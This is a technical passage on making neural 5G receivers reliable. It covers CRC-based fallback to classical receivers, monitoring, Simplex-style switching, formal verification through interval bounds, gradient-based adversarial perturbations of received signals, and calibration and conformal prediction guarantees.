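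The CRC is a better judge than either detector, because it tests whether the data are right. A base station can use it as follows:

1. Decode the neural receiver's soft bits and check the CRC.
2. If the check passes, accept the block.
3. If it fails, run the classical receiver, decode its soft bits and check again.
4. If that check fails too, ask the phone to resend.

Apart from rare undetected errors, a block is then lost only if both receivers fail on it, so the loss rate is the lower end of the bound above. There is no threshold to tune. With three pilot symbols, the classical receiver decodes blocks that the neural receiver loses, and at 500 Hz the link depends on the neural receiver. In the invented example from the section on measured error rates, the neural receiver lost 4.9% of blocks and the classical receiver lost 10%. The neural receiver failed on 40% of the blocks the classical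 receiver lost, so the two together would lose 4%.

Elnashar considered this design and set it aside because it could double the decoding cost. His component timings allow a comparison. The table adds them up for one slot in milliseconds, on a workstation processor (CPU) and on a graphics processor (GPU):

| Design | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Neural receiver, one decoding | 81.2 | 32.6 |
| Both receivers, disagreement detector, one decoding | 85.1 | 46.0 |
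| Both receivers, two decodings | 94.0 | 54.3 |
| CRC arbitration, average when 10% of first decodings fail | 82.5 | 34.8 |

Elnashar reports that detect-and-rollback adds less than 5% to the neural receiver's time on both platforms. This is correct on the CPU, but his GPU totals show an increase of 41% because the classical receiver took 13.1 ms there. On the GPU, the 5% figure holds only for the detector.

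On average, CRC arbitration takes less time than detect-and-rollback on both processors, since it runs the classical receiver only after a failure. Its worst case takes longer, which matters because the phone is waiting for a reply. A silent failure produces the worst case on every block. It also slows the first decoding, because a decoder that never succeeds runs to its limit, 25 rounds in this benchmark. A manufacturer could size the hardware for two full decodings per block. Alternatively, the base station could skip the second decoding when time runs out and ask for a retransmission, which reduces capacity but doesn't affect correctness. All the timings far exceed this set-up's 1 ms slot, so only their proportions are informative, and those depend heavily on the hardware.

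*Neural CRC Prediction for 5G NR URLLC* (2026) describes a network that predicts, from the received samples and least-squares channel estimates, whether a block will pass its CRC before the decoder has finished. A base station could use this prediction to choose which receiver's output to decode first. The predictor takes almost the same input as a neural receiver, so unfamiliar conditions might cause both to fail at once. As long as the real CRC still determines whether a block is accepted, a wrong prediction wastes time or loses a block but does not let corrupted data through.

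Undetected errors limit how far a base station can rely on the CRC alone. Suppose the neural network fails silently on every block for a whole day, at 400 blocks per second, the uplink rate in the conformance tests. That makes 34.6 million failed decodings. A 24-bit CRC wrongly passes one in 17 million, so about two would get through. Small 5G blocks carry a 16-bit CRC, which would let through more than 500. The base station can lower these numbers by also requiring the code's own parity equations to hold. It is better to stop using a network that keeps failing, so a base station with CRC arbitration still needs the settings lookup and some monitoring.

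Elnashar's benchmark leaves out how silent failure affects retransmissions. The base station combines soft bits across attempts, so the output of a silently failing network would also damage the next decoding. Storing soft bits separately for each receiver avoids this but doubles the memory.

### Monitoring a link that adapts

A neural receiver that loses every block is easy to notice within a few slots, although a phone moving behind a building can cause the same run of failures. One that underperforms by 1 or 2 dB is harder to notice, because link adaptation lowers the data rate and still holds the block error rate near 10%. At an SNR of 0 dB, a receiver that needs 2 dB more than it should loses about 29% of the capacity given by Shannon's formula, log₂(1 + SNR). At 10 dB it loses 17%.

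A drop in the correction that link adaptation applies to the measured signal quality is one sign of trouble. If the correction settles 2 dB lower than last month at the same measured SNR, something between the antenna and the decoder has become worse. Interference and faulty hardware can also lower it, so the drop alone doesn't show that the receiver is at fault.

Decoding the same blocks with both receivers separates differences between the receivers from changes in the channel. The base station could run the classical receiver on 1% of slots and count the blocks that only one receiver decodes. At 400 blocks per second, it would compare four blocks per second, and the neural receiver would fail to decode about one every 2.5 seconds. If the neural receiver has become 2 dB worse than the classical one, link adaptation will have chosen rates that the classical receiver handles easily, so it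 will decode nearly all the blocks that the neural receiver fails to decode. Collecting twenty such blocks takes less than a minute. If the receivers were equally good, then out of 20 blocks that only one of them decoded, the classical receiver would be the one that succeeded on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The blocks must be well separated in time for this test, or a single fade could determine the result for most of them.

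Sampling would use far less processing than running both receivers all the time, but it would miss brief or rare failures, which the lookup and the CRC would together have to handle.

CRC arbitration makes monitoring more necessary. If the classical receiver decodes the blocks that the neural receiver loses, the link keeps working while the neural receiver deteriorates, and link adaptation follows the combined result. The operator would see nothing unusual until conditions arose in which both receivers failed. The base station should therefore record which receiver decoded each block and report how often the fallback was needed.

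To choose what to monitor, Neasamoni Santhi and colleagues added random noise to a working receiver's classical channel estimates during over-the-air transmissions, in steps from zero to twice the estimates' average size. They kept the base station measurements that got steadily worse as the noise increased, and removed those that duplicated one another. An operator could use the same method on a neural receiver to find which alarms respond to a known amount of damage, although added noise is a milder fault than a confident wrong answer.

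### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to address a similar problem with complex control software. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can analyse, and a decision module that switches between them. For a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart, engineers calculate the set of angles and speeds from which the simple controller is certain to recover. The complex controller can operate without restriction inside this set. When the pendulum approaches the edge of this set, the decision module switches to the simple controller.

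The resulting guarantee depends on the simple controller's proof, a correct calculation of the safe set and a working decision module. The idea is attractive for neural networks because the guarantee does not depend on the complex controller.

For a base station, the safe set is the range of conditions in which the classical receiver performs acceptably. In the benchmark, 500 Hz with two pilot symbols was outside that range. Engineers can enlarge the set by configuring a third pilot symbol for fast phones, so that the receiver interpolates over shorter gaps. Elnashar changed one setting at a time, so the benchmark does not show how well this would work at 500 Hz. The public DeepRx network failed on the three-symbol pattern, at least for a nearly stationary phone. To have both a neural receiver and a credible fallback for the same fast phone, a manufacturer would have to train the network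 on the pilot patterns that the fallback requires.

Keeping enough pilots for the classical receiver also gives up part of the capacity that a neural receiver could gain by using fewer.

Elnashar's detectors monitor the outputs of the two receivers, one of which is the component being checked, whereas a Simplex decision module monitors the pendulum. The settings lookup is closer to Simplex because it compares known conditions with a set fixed in advance.

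CRC arbitration can act after a failure, which a Simplex module cannot. A Simplex module controlling a pendulum has to switch controllers before the pendulum falls, because the fall can't be undone. A base station can briefly keep the received grid and process it again, or ask the phone to resend. Software engineers have long used the term "recovery block" for a program that runs one version, tests the result and runs another version if the test fails. For ordinary mobile data, where a retransmission is acceptable, this approach is easier to justify than any prediction of when the neural network will fail. For services that cannot wait, the base station has less time for a second attempt, so the advance decision about which receiver to use matters more.

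Like Simplex, the ARCHES testbed defaults to the classical estimator, both at startup and if the control program fails. But this fallback depends on a successful copy. The later stages of the receiver always read their channel estimate from the learned estimator's memory area, so choosing the classical estimator means copying its result there. If the copy failed, the learned estimate would stay in place. Neasamoni Santhi and colleagues chose this layout for speed, because the learned estimator already takes up most of the time available.

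They also keep the switching policy outside the signal-processing software, so that operators can replace or retrain it without changing the rest. In a Simplex argument, the decision module is among the parts engineers have to verify, so a policy that changes after approval would need checking again after each change, as the receiver's weights do.

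## Proofs and attacks as tests of worst-case behaviour

Elnashar's 16 scenarios exposed one silent failure, and running a seventeenth would not have ruled out another. A certificate could, because it is a mathematical proof that a given network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated set, including inputs no one has simulated or measured.

The LMMSE guarantee concerns an average over many slots, whereas a certificate must hold for each input in a set, regardless of how often that input occurs. If a single input in the set breaks the limit, there is no certificate, even if a base station would almost never receive that input.

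In an attack, engineers search the set for an input that breaks the limit. Finding one shows that the limit does not hold across the whole set, but a failed search does not prove that no such input exists.

### How bounds pass through a network

The simplest way to build a certificate is interval bound propagation. The verifier (the program that looks for the proof) replaces every number in the network with a range and works out each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the method and its weakness:

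f(x) = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x)

Here relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. The first unit receives 2x − 1, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. All of these values are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged.
2. The second unit receives x, which lies in [0.9, 1.1], and relu again changes nothing.
3. The smallest possible difference is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

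On this range f(x) = x − 1, so the true output lies in [−0.1, 0.1], but the verifier computes [−0.3, 0.3]. Its bound is too wide because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. An output of −0.3 would require x to be 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other.

The bound is sound, meaning that it always contains the true range, but it is three times as wide as that range, and any further layer starts from this wide bound. If engineers add 1 to the output and feed it into a second copy of the network, the bound becomes [−0.9, 0.9]. A third copy gives [−1.9, 2.7], while the true range is still [−0.1, 0.1]. An engineer who needed to show that the output never exceeds 0.2 could not do so with these bounds, although the claim is true.

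Verifiers reduce this looseness in two ways. The first is to carry formulas instead of ranges. A verifier that stores 2x − 1 and x as expressions can subtract them and get x − 1 exactly. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives an example in which a steering angle must stay below 20. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the claim, while formulas give [6, 16], which proves it. When a unit's input can be either positive or negative, the verifier encloses relu between two straight lines, and the gap between them loosens the bounds.

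The second way is to split the input set. Cutting the range of x in half tightens the interval bound from [−0.3, 0.3] to [−0.2, 0.2], and 20 pieces give [−0.11, 0.11]. Cutting each input into 20 pieces makes 400 boxes for two inputs and 8,000 for three, so the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading verifier that combines both methods, splitting only the boxes where the formulas are inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

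This has made verification practical for some networks, including the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that a later section covers. But deciding every case exactly is NP-hard, and the computing time of every known method rises steeply in the worst case. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, for normally trained image classifiers, verifiers could prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which no attack succeeded.

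A proof also applies only to the network as the verifier models it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but processors round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with planted backdoors. Two algorithms from one leading verifier, both of which ignore rounding errors, wrongly reported 97% of the test images as safe. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the same difficulty in judging the annual contest, which that verifier won. An input very close to the limit may violate it on one machine but not on another, so they fixed the software version used to check such cases. They acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. Running a base station's receiver in reduced precision to save time would widen the gap between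 the network in the proof and the network in service.

### Certified radio components

Researchers have certified several learned radio components, most of which do a much simpler job than a receiver. *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (Shen and Li, 2025) applies interval analysis to neural networks that decode short error-correcting codes on a channel with Gaussian noise. It gives an upper bound on the harm that interference within a given power range could do, which Shen and Li propose as a measure of how well a decoder resists attack. *Certified Robustness of Antenna Selecting Neural Networks for Massive MIMO Wireless Communications* (Kim, Lim and Choi, 2025) certifies a network that chooses which of a base station's antennas to switch on.

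A group at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and George Mason University has verified a network that sets transmit power for a base station with many antennas. Such control networks are easier to verify because they have few outputs, but the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) finds that exact verification takes a lot of computation when a control network is large or takes in many measurements.

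The same group produced the most detailed results for a component that processes received signals. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends small pictures without separate steps for compression and error correction. One network turns the picture into radio symbols, and another, the decoder, turns the received symbols back into a picture.

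Each certificate covers the decoder's behaviour on one picture. The input set is a box around the transmitted symbols that extends three standard deviations of the noise in each direction. The output limit applies to the average pixel error, which ranges from 0 (no error) to 1 (the largest possible error).

At first the method proved nothing about the largest decoder, because its bound was above 1 at every signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The researchers traced this to the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. They estimated this constant by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which gave an upper limit of 215.6. They then trained the decoder further with a penalty on this product, which cut it to 25.5. The table shows the effect at an SNR of 30 dB.

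| Parameters | Bound on pixel error, ordinary training | Bound after the special training | Loss of picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.72 dB |
| 29,100 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.14 dB |
| 143,400 | Above 1 | 0.08 | 2.01 dB |

The proof for the largest decoder came with a loss of 2.01 dB, raising the mean squared error of its ordinary output by about 59%. The smallest decoder lost 0.72 dB and got no tighter bound at this SNR.

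Fading caused the same problem as in the tiny network. After a receiver has corrected for the channel, a small phase error remains, and it rotates all the symbols by the same angle. Interval bounds let each symbol rotate independently, so they cover cases that cannot happen. Le and colleagues added the rotation to the network as a first layer, so that the verifier handled one shared angle. For the smallest decoder at 20 dB, a phase error of up to 10 degrees raised the bound from 0.32 to 0.52 with independent rotations, but only to 0.33 with the shared angle. For the largest decoder with the same phase error, using the shared angle increased the number of certified cases from 19 to 192 out of 350.

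Those cases are less impressive than they sound, because the limits on average pixel error were 0.25 to 0.40. A plain mid-grey image would have an average error of 0.25 against a picture whose pixel values were spread evenly from black to white.

The paper also reports sending ten pictures between two real radios, 30 times each. The worst pixel error was 0.082, below the bound of 0.128 for that picture. This supports the channel model at one operating point, a strong signal of 27.4 dB. The check took about a tenth of a second per query, so the paper suggests that a receiver could recertify itself whenever its conditions change. For networks that operators retrain at each site, that would be an advantage over laboratory tests that take hours.

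Earlier in 2026, the same four researchers presented a tool called VSCAN in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026). It covers a chain of three networks, with about 160,000 parameters in total, that encode a picture, decode it and name the object it shows. Each property requires the name to stay the same under a stated amount of blur, channel noise and deliberate interference. Of 600 such properties, the tool proved 263 and found counterexamples to 291.

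The better of two verifiers proved 150 of 300 properties when the system transmitted 16 values per picture, 13 with 32 values, and only one with 64. The study concludes that compact signals are more secure, but its counts may instead reflect the difficulty of verifying larger systems. The same verifier found 105 counterexamples with 16 values and 94 with 64, so the larger systems were, if anything, slightly harder to break. The number of properties on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 45 to 205.

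No one appears to have published a certificate for a complete neural receiver, and Le and colleagues list none in their review of earlier wireless work. Input size is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. Le and colleagues' largest decoder has 143,400 parameters, about as many as NVIDIA's two-round receiver, but its input is 256 complex symbols, whereas a slot with 128 subcarriers and two antennas has 3,584. Deciding what the proof should establish is an even harder problem.

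### The specification problem

Certificates for image classifiers usually guarantee that a small change in the input does not change the answer. The equivalent for a receiver would guarantee that a small change in the received signal causes only a small change in the soft bits. An operator has little use for that guarantee.

A network that gave zero for every soft bit would be perfectly stable but useless as a receiver. The public DeepRx network might also be stable on the pilot pattern where it lost every block, since soft bits can be stable and still wrong.

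A good receiver may also lack a robustness certificate, because a correct demapper has to be very sensitive to its input when a strong, clean signal justifies high confidence. For one bit sent as +1 or −1 with h = 1, the soft-bit formula shows that the correct soft bit changes 40 times as fast as the received signal at an SNR of 10 dB and 400 times as fast at 20 dB. The special training that made the image decoder certifiable would push a demapper towards soft bits that are too small.

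Engineers cannot prove that a neural receiver recovers the data for every channel and noise pattern in a realistic set, because even the best possible receiver would sometimes fail. The set would include deep fades in which the signal almost disappears, and noise that turns one valid symbol into another. Operators instead need a statement about probability, such as that the receiver loses fewer than 10% of blocks at a given SNR over the channels at a given site.

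A certificate can contribute to a probability if engineers know how often the input falls inside the certified set. If the receiver provably decodes every input in the set, then

BLER ≤ P(input outside the set)

The boxes used so far are poorly suited to this purpose. In the image study, as the researchers point out, each of the 512 real numbers in the received signal stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but all 512 do so at once only about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of transmissions, the signal falls outside the box and the certificate does not apply, although the picture may still be fine. All 7,168 real numbers in the slot described above would stay within three standard deviations at once only about four times in a billion.

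The box is also too large because it makes the proof cover noise that practically never occurs. At its corners, every number is off by three standard deviations, so the noise power is nine times its usual value, or 9.5 dB higher. A ball of the right radius would fit Gaussian noise much better, since the total noise power in a slot varies little. But a ball still contains rare, carefully arranged patterns that do far more damage than typical noise of the same power, and a proof has to cover those too.

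Calculating P(input outside the set) requires a probability distribution over channels as well as noise, and the channels at a particular mast may not follow the assumed distribution. The guarantee would therefore depend on the same condition as the LMMSE formula. Each proof would also cover only one transmitted grid of symbols, just as each image certificate covers only one picture, and the number of possible grids is astronomical.

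One way round the problem is to specify the new component relative to an old one. *A Framework for Learning and Reliability Certification in Neural Polar Decoding* (Zhu, Xu and You, 2026) does this for decoders of polar codes, another family of error-correcting codes. It bounds the "excess" block error rate, meaning the neural decoder's rate minus that of the classical decoder on the same channel. It also bounds how many more blocks the network could lose if engineers change its weights slightly, for instance by rounding them. This second bound is calculated from how far each of the original network's outputs is from the threshold between 0 and 1.

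This is much closer to what an operator needs after retraining a receiver. But the evidence comes from independent sample frames, so the result holds with a stated confidence and only for the channel that produced the samples. For example, if two fixed decoders agree on all 2,995 sampled frames, we can be 95% confident that their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The next section covers guarantees of this type.

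Relative properties may also suit formal proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, the second version of the standard language for stating properties to verifiers, released in 2026, can express claims that involve several networks, which was not possible before. An engineer could ask a verifier to prove that, in every slot of a stated kind, retrained weights give each soft bit the same sign as the approved weights unless its value is close to zero under both. Such a proof would not give a block error rate, but it would limit how far one update could move the receiver from the version that passed its tests. No one has yet tried this on a neural receiver.

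### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Because proofs are out of reach, engineers may try to show robustness by attacking a receiver and reporting little effect. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, October 2026), a study led from Nokia, gives reason for caution about such results. It simulated a 5G uplink with QPSK, two receive antennas and the standard error-correcting code, and tested two neural receivers, one with 4.86 million parameters and a reduced DeepRx with 0.64 million.

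Attacks of this type add a small disturbance to the received signal, with a fixed limit on its power. The search for the disturbance uses the gradient, which measures how the receiver's errors would change with a slight change in each input value, and takes one or more steps in the direction that increases the errors most. The study compared the result with random noise of the same power, which is the right baseline because any added power does some harm.

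The standard attacks were no more effective than the random noise. A team that ran only these tests could have reported that both receivers withstood deliberate interference as well as they withstood ordinary noise.

A search with 100 steps did no more damage than a search with one, which was suspicious. The measured gradient almost vanished on its way back through the decoder, which follows the neural network. The decoder combines soft bits with a function that flattens out when confidence is high, so a slight change in its input has almost no effect on its output. Each round of decoding weakened the gradient by a factor of ten to a hundred, and after four or five rounds there was practically nothing left to guide the search. This happened with both networks, so the apparent robustness came from the decoder's arithmetic and not from either receiver.

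Guiding the search by errors measured before the decoder or in its early rounds then raised the block error rate by one to four orders of magnitude at the same power. When the disturbance had about 16% of the signal's power, the larger network lost 63% of its blocks and the smaller one lost 29%, about 10,000 times its loss from random noise. The disturbances were designed on one set of simulated channels and applied to others.

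Saini and colleagues state that this is a vulnerability of the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out over the air. They added the disturbance directly at the base station's antennas, with perfect timing and full knowledge of the network's weights. A real transmitter's signal would first pass through its own radio channel, which limits the patterns it could produce. They tested only one SNR and one type of channel.

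An attack result is a lower limit on the possible harm, and a better search can raise it. In the VSCAN study, a search that did not know which picture was being sent broke an average of 241 of the 600 properties, while a search with full knowledge broke 291. An assurance case that relies on a failed attack should at least show that the same attack does more damage than random noise at some power, and that several steps do more damage than one. If neither is true, the test itself is probably faulty, whether or not the receiver is robust.

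### Classical receivers under deliberate interference

The Nokia study did not test a classical receiver, so it gives no evidence that neural receivers are more vulnerable. Classical receivers are easy to disturb too. Interference on the pilots corrupts the channel estimate and every later step. A receiver that uses one noise estimate for the whole band will be overconfident in any part of the band where interference is concentrated. Saini and colleagues mention an earlier tool, PyJama, which uses gradients to optimise a jammer against classical receivers.

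Engineers can calculate the worst case exactly for the linear part of a classical receiver. In the single-pilot example, the estimate is 0.909 times the received pilot, which is a complete certificate that interference of any shape moves the estimate by exactly 0.909 times its own size. If the interference is unrelated to the signal and has the same power as the noise, the average error rises from 0.091 to 0.174. For a filter over a whole slot of pilots, the largest singular value of the filter's matrix replaces 0.909 as the worst-case factor.

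The certificate covers only the linear part of the receiver. It does not cover the equaliser, which divides by the channel estimate or does something close to it, so a small error in that estimate matters much more when the channel is weak. No one has a useful worst-case bound for a complete classical receiver either.

Attack measurements exist mainly for decoders, which the 5G neural receivers do not replace. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Channel Decoding Systems*, Babu and Ameer (2020) reported that classical decoders withstood attacks better than learned ones. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) designed a disturbance against one learned decoder, ECCT, and applied it to another, CrossMPT, and to two classical decoders. The table shows how rarely each decoder lost a block at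 the highest of three signal levels.

| Decoder | No interference | Random noise of equal power | Disturbance designed against ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT (learned) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 17 |
| CrossMPT (learned) | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 55 |
| Min-sum (classical) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Sum-product (classical) | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

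The paper describes the disturbance as having a thousandth of the signal's energy, but its formula limits the amplitude to a thousandth of the signal's, which would make the energy a millionth. The better of the learned decoders was fragile under this disturbance, yet it only slightly outperformed sum-product without interference.

The comparison favours the classical decoders because the researchers never designed a disturbance against them. CrossMPT is a fairer comparison, since it also faced a disturbance meant for another decoder. Its losses rose about 300-fold, while those of sum-product rose 1.5-fold, which suggests that the two learned decoders share a weakness that the classical ones lack. The classical decoders may have other weaknesses that this test could not find. An attack aimed at sum-product would also run into the vanishing gradients that misled the standard attacks in the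 Nokia study, so a simple version could easily make the decoder look safer than it is.

There is less evidence for complete receivers. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *AIR*, attacked DeepReceiver, a network that replaces the entire chain, including the decoder. They limited the disturbance's average and peak power to what a real transmitter could produce, and still raised the bit error rate above 10% without knowing the network's weights or the signals it would receive. In a 5G neural receiver, which keeps the standard decoder and the CRC, the likely harm is lost capacity. To find out whether a neural receiver loses more than a classical one, researchers would have to attack both on the same channels and at the same power, with disturbances designed separately for each.

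## Statistical guarantees from sampled data

Engineers can estimate a neural receiver's error rate at a particular mast, and how far to trust its soft bits, without a formula for the network. They need samples from the conditions in which the receiver will be used, and any statistical guarantee holds only if those samples resemble future signals.

### Calibration

A receiver is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, a soft bit of magnitude 2.2 means 90% confidence, so about 90% of such bits should be right. A calibrated receiver can still be inaccurate. The useless receiver from the previous section, whose soft bits are all zero, is perfectly calibrated because it gives 50% confidence and is right half the time.

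Calibration matters because the decoder adds each soft bit to the evidence from the parity equations. Suppose a bit is 1 and two parity equations contribute +1 each, but the receiver's soft bit wrongly favors 0. If the receiver is calibrated and outputs −0.5, which means 62% confidence, the total is +1.5 and the decoder corrects the bit. If the receiver is overconfident and outputs −2.2, the total is −0.2 and the error remains.

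Raviv, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning*, isolated the effect of calibration on decoding in simulations with four phones and four antennas. They compared two versions of a learned detector that chose the wrong symbol about equally often but differed in calibration. When both fed the same decoder, fewer wrong bits remained after decoding with the better-calibrated version. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which sorts symbols into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate across the bands, weighted by the number of symbols in each.

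An average like this can hide a failure in one condition. Suppose five-sixths of the bits with 90% confidence come from slow-moving phones and are right 98% of the time, while the other sixth come from fast-moving phones and are right 50% of the time. Overall, exactly 90% are right, so the calibration error in that band is zero. But the decoder treats the bits from fast-moving phones as good evidence, although they are no better than random guesses. The confidence vote between two receivers, described in the section on fallback, has the same weakness.

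A common repair, temperature scaling, divides all soft bits by one number chosen on held-out data. This corrects uniform overconfidence, but one number can't fix this example, where the slow phones' soft bits should grow and the fast phones' should shrink to zero. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, note that such repairs also have no guarantee that holds for every data distribution.

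### Bayesian receivers

Networks trained on little data tend to be overconfident, because one set of weights fits the training examples too closely. In Bayesian learning, engineers keep a probability distribution over the weights, draw several sets from it and average the resulting outputs. Where the draws disagree, the average is less confident.

Raviv and colleagues studied DeepSIC, a detector that cancels interference between phones in rounds, with a small network for each phone in each round. They trained it on at most a few hundred pilots and averaged five draws. When they averaged only the final outputs, the estimates passed between rounds could still be overconfident, and on a linear simulated channel the detector made more symbol errors than one trained in the ordinary way. Averaging after every small network worked better, reducing the required SNR by up to 1.5 dB with an eight-point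 constellation. On a more realistic indoor channel, a Bayesian detector and a Bayesian decoder each reduced the required SNR by up to 0.8 dB.

These gains may not carry over to a 5G base station. The study compared learned receivers only with each other, and all its detectors learned from very few examples. A network pretrained on millions of simulated slots has less of this kind of overconfidence to correct. Five draws also take five times the arithmetic, which is hard to fit into 1 ms even if they run in parallel. Raviv and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not improve reliability if its assumptions about the weights or the data are wrong.

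### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces those assumptions with a counting argument. Its output is a set of possible answers, and the guarantee is that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a demodulator and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Train the network. Then take 99 received symbols that it was not trained on and whose true values are known. These are the calibration samples.
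2. Give each sample a score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true constellation point. A high score means that the network gave the truth a low probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.
4. For each new symbol, score every constellation point and output all those at or below the threshold. If the network gives the four QPSK points probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, the output is the first two.

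This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new symbol from the 99 calibration samples, the score of its true point is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true point. This holds regardless of the network's quality, but a poor network produces high scores, which lead to a high threshold and large sets, in the extreme the whole constellation every time.

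The guarantee assumes that the 100 samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independence, because the samples may all share one unknown channel, provided the new symbol shares it too.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 samples, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 samples by about 1.

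Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on an eight-point constellation at an SNR of 5 dB, with a transmitter whose hardware distorted the symbols. They ran 50 trials, each with a new channel and 100 test symbols. They also built naive sets by adding the most probable points until the network's probabilities for them totaled 90%. With few training samples, the naive sets contained the true symbol less than 90% of the time, even with Bayesian learning. The sets from every conformal version contained it more than 90% of the time, but they were larger.

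The basic method uses half the data for training and half for calibration. Cohen and colleagues also tried training many networks, each on all but one of the samples. This version gave the smallest prediction sets, but when the target coverage is 90%, the proof guarantees only 80%.

Like calibration, this coverage can hold on average but fail in a particular condition. An operator could set a separate threshold for each pilot pattern or range of speeds, as *ConformalHDC* (2026), a method for decoding neural activity, does for each label. With a 90% target, each pattern or range needs at least nine calibration samples, and many more for a stable threshold.

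### From symbols to whole packets

A 5G decoder takes soft bits as input, so it can make little direct use of a set of candidate symbols. Coverage can also be high for individual symbols but low for a whole block. If each set contains the true symbol 99.9% of the time and misses are independent, all the sets in a block of 3,000 symbols contain their true symbols only about 5% of the time.

*Conformal Decode-or-Erase* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to whole messages. Its neural receiver processes a packet symbol by symbol and, at fixed checkpoints, forms a conformal set of candidate messages. If the set contains a single message, the receiver accepts it. If this has not happened by the end of the packet, the receiver requests a retransmission. It can accept a wrong message only when the true one is outside the set, so the chosen miss probability also limits the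 rate of undetected errors. Each checkpoint adds a chance of excluding the true message, so the miss probability has to be divided among the checkpoints.

Song and colleagues simulated a channel with noise but no fading, 16 possible messages and packets of 32 QPSK symbols. They calibrated the receiver on 2,000 packets. With a 5% error limit and an SNR per bit of 4 dB, it accepted a wrong message in 1.2% of packets and used 48% fewer symbols than the same network processing every packet to the end. Without the conformal rule, that network was wrong in about 4% of packets. The drawback is that rejected packets must be retransmitted. In one test with a 10% limit and eight checkpoints, the receiver rejected 46% of packets, and 53% when the limit was divided equally among the checkpoints.

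Although called a certificate, the limit applies to an average over packets and calibration sets, not to every input as a proof would. It is also hard to make strict, because it cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1) for n calibration packets. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 100,000 packets, and eight equal checkpoints would need 800,000 to be useful. The 3/n rule needs a comparable number, 300,000 error-free blocks, and supports a stronger statement, about one particular receiver at 95% confidence.

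A base station already has a CRC, which keeps the rate of undetected errors far below 5% without any calibration data. In the same simulations, a classical maximum-likelihood decoder made no errors on full-length packets, so the benefit of the conformal receiver is that it decides earlier.

Su and colleagues instead fix the size of the set, for instance the number of antenna beams that a base station has time to try, and then estimate how likely the set is to miss the right answer. A set of fixed size suits equipment that has a fixed amount of time better than one of unpredictable size. In their three applications, including beam identification and interference detection, the estimates were about as accurate as the network's own probabilities, but came with a guarantee.

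### Theory about the trained network

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box. A different line of theory asks what training itself can guarantee. Hu and colleagues split a learned channel estimator's error into three parts:

- the error of the best possible estimator, called the minimum mean-square error (MMSE) estimator;
- the approximation error, which arises if the network is too small to reproduce that estimator;
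- the generalisation error, which arises because the training data are limited.

On a linear channel with Gaussian statistics, the approximation error can be exactly zero. The best estimator applies the LMMSE weight, which is 0.909 in the earlier one-pilot example. Because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z for any z, a network with two hidden units can compute that estimator as 0.909·relu(z) − 0.909·relu(−z). For nonlinear channels, Hu and colleagues prove that a network with few layers can come as close as desired to the MMSE estimator. Seven hidden layers are enough for 64 real-valued inputs, but the theorem does not give the required width.

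They also argue that the generalisation error goes to zero as the training data grow without limit, assuming that training finds the best weights for its data. The argument does not give the size of the error for 20,000 samples or any other finite number. It also relies on the law of large numbers, which applies directly to a network fixed in advance, but training chooses the weights using the data. To cover trained networks, engineers need a bound that holds for all possible weights at once.

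Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, derive one for an unfolded decoder of error-correcting codes. With a chosen probability 1 − δ, the true bit error rate exceeds the rate on the training data by at most

4/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ) + 12·√( (n·d²·T + 1)(T + 1)/m · ln(8·√(mn)·w·d·b) )

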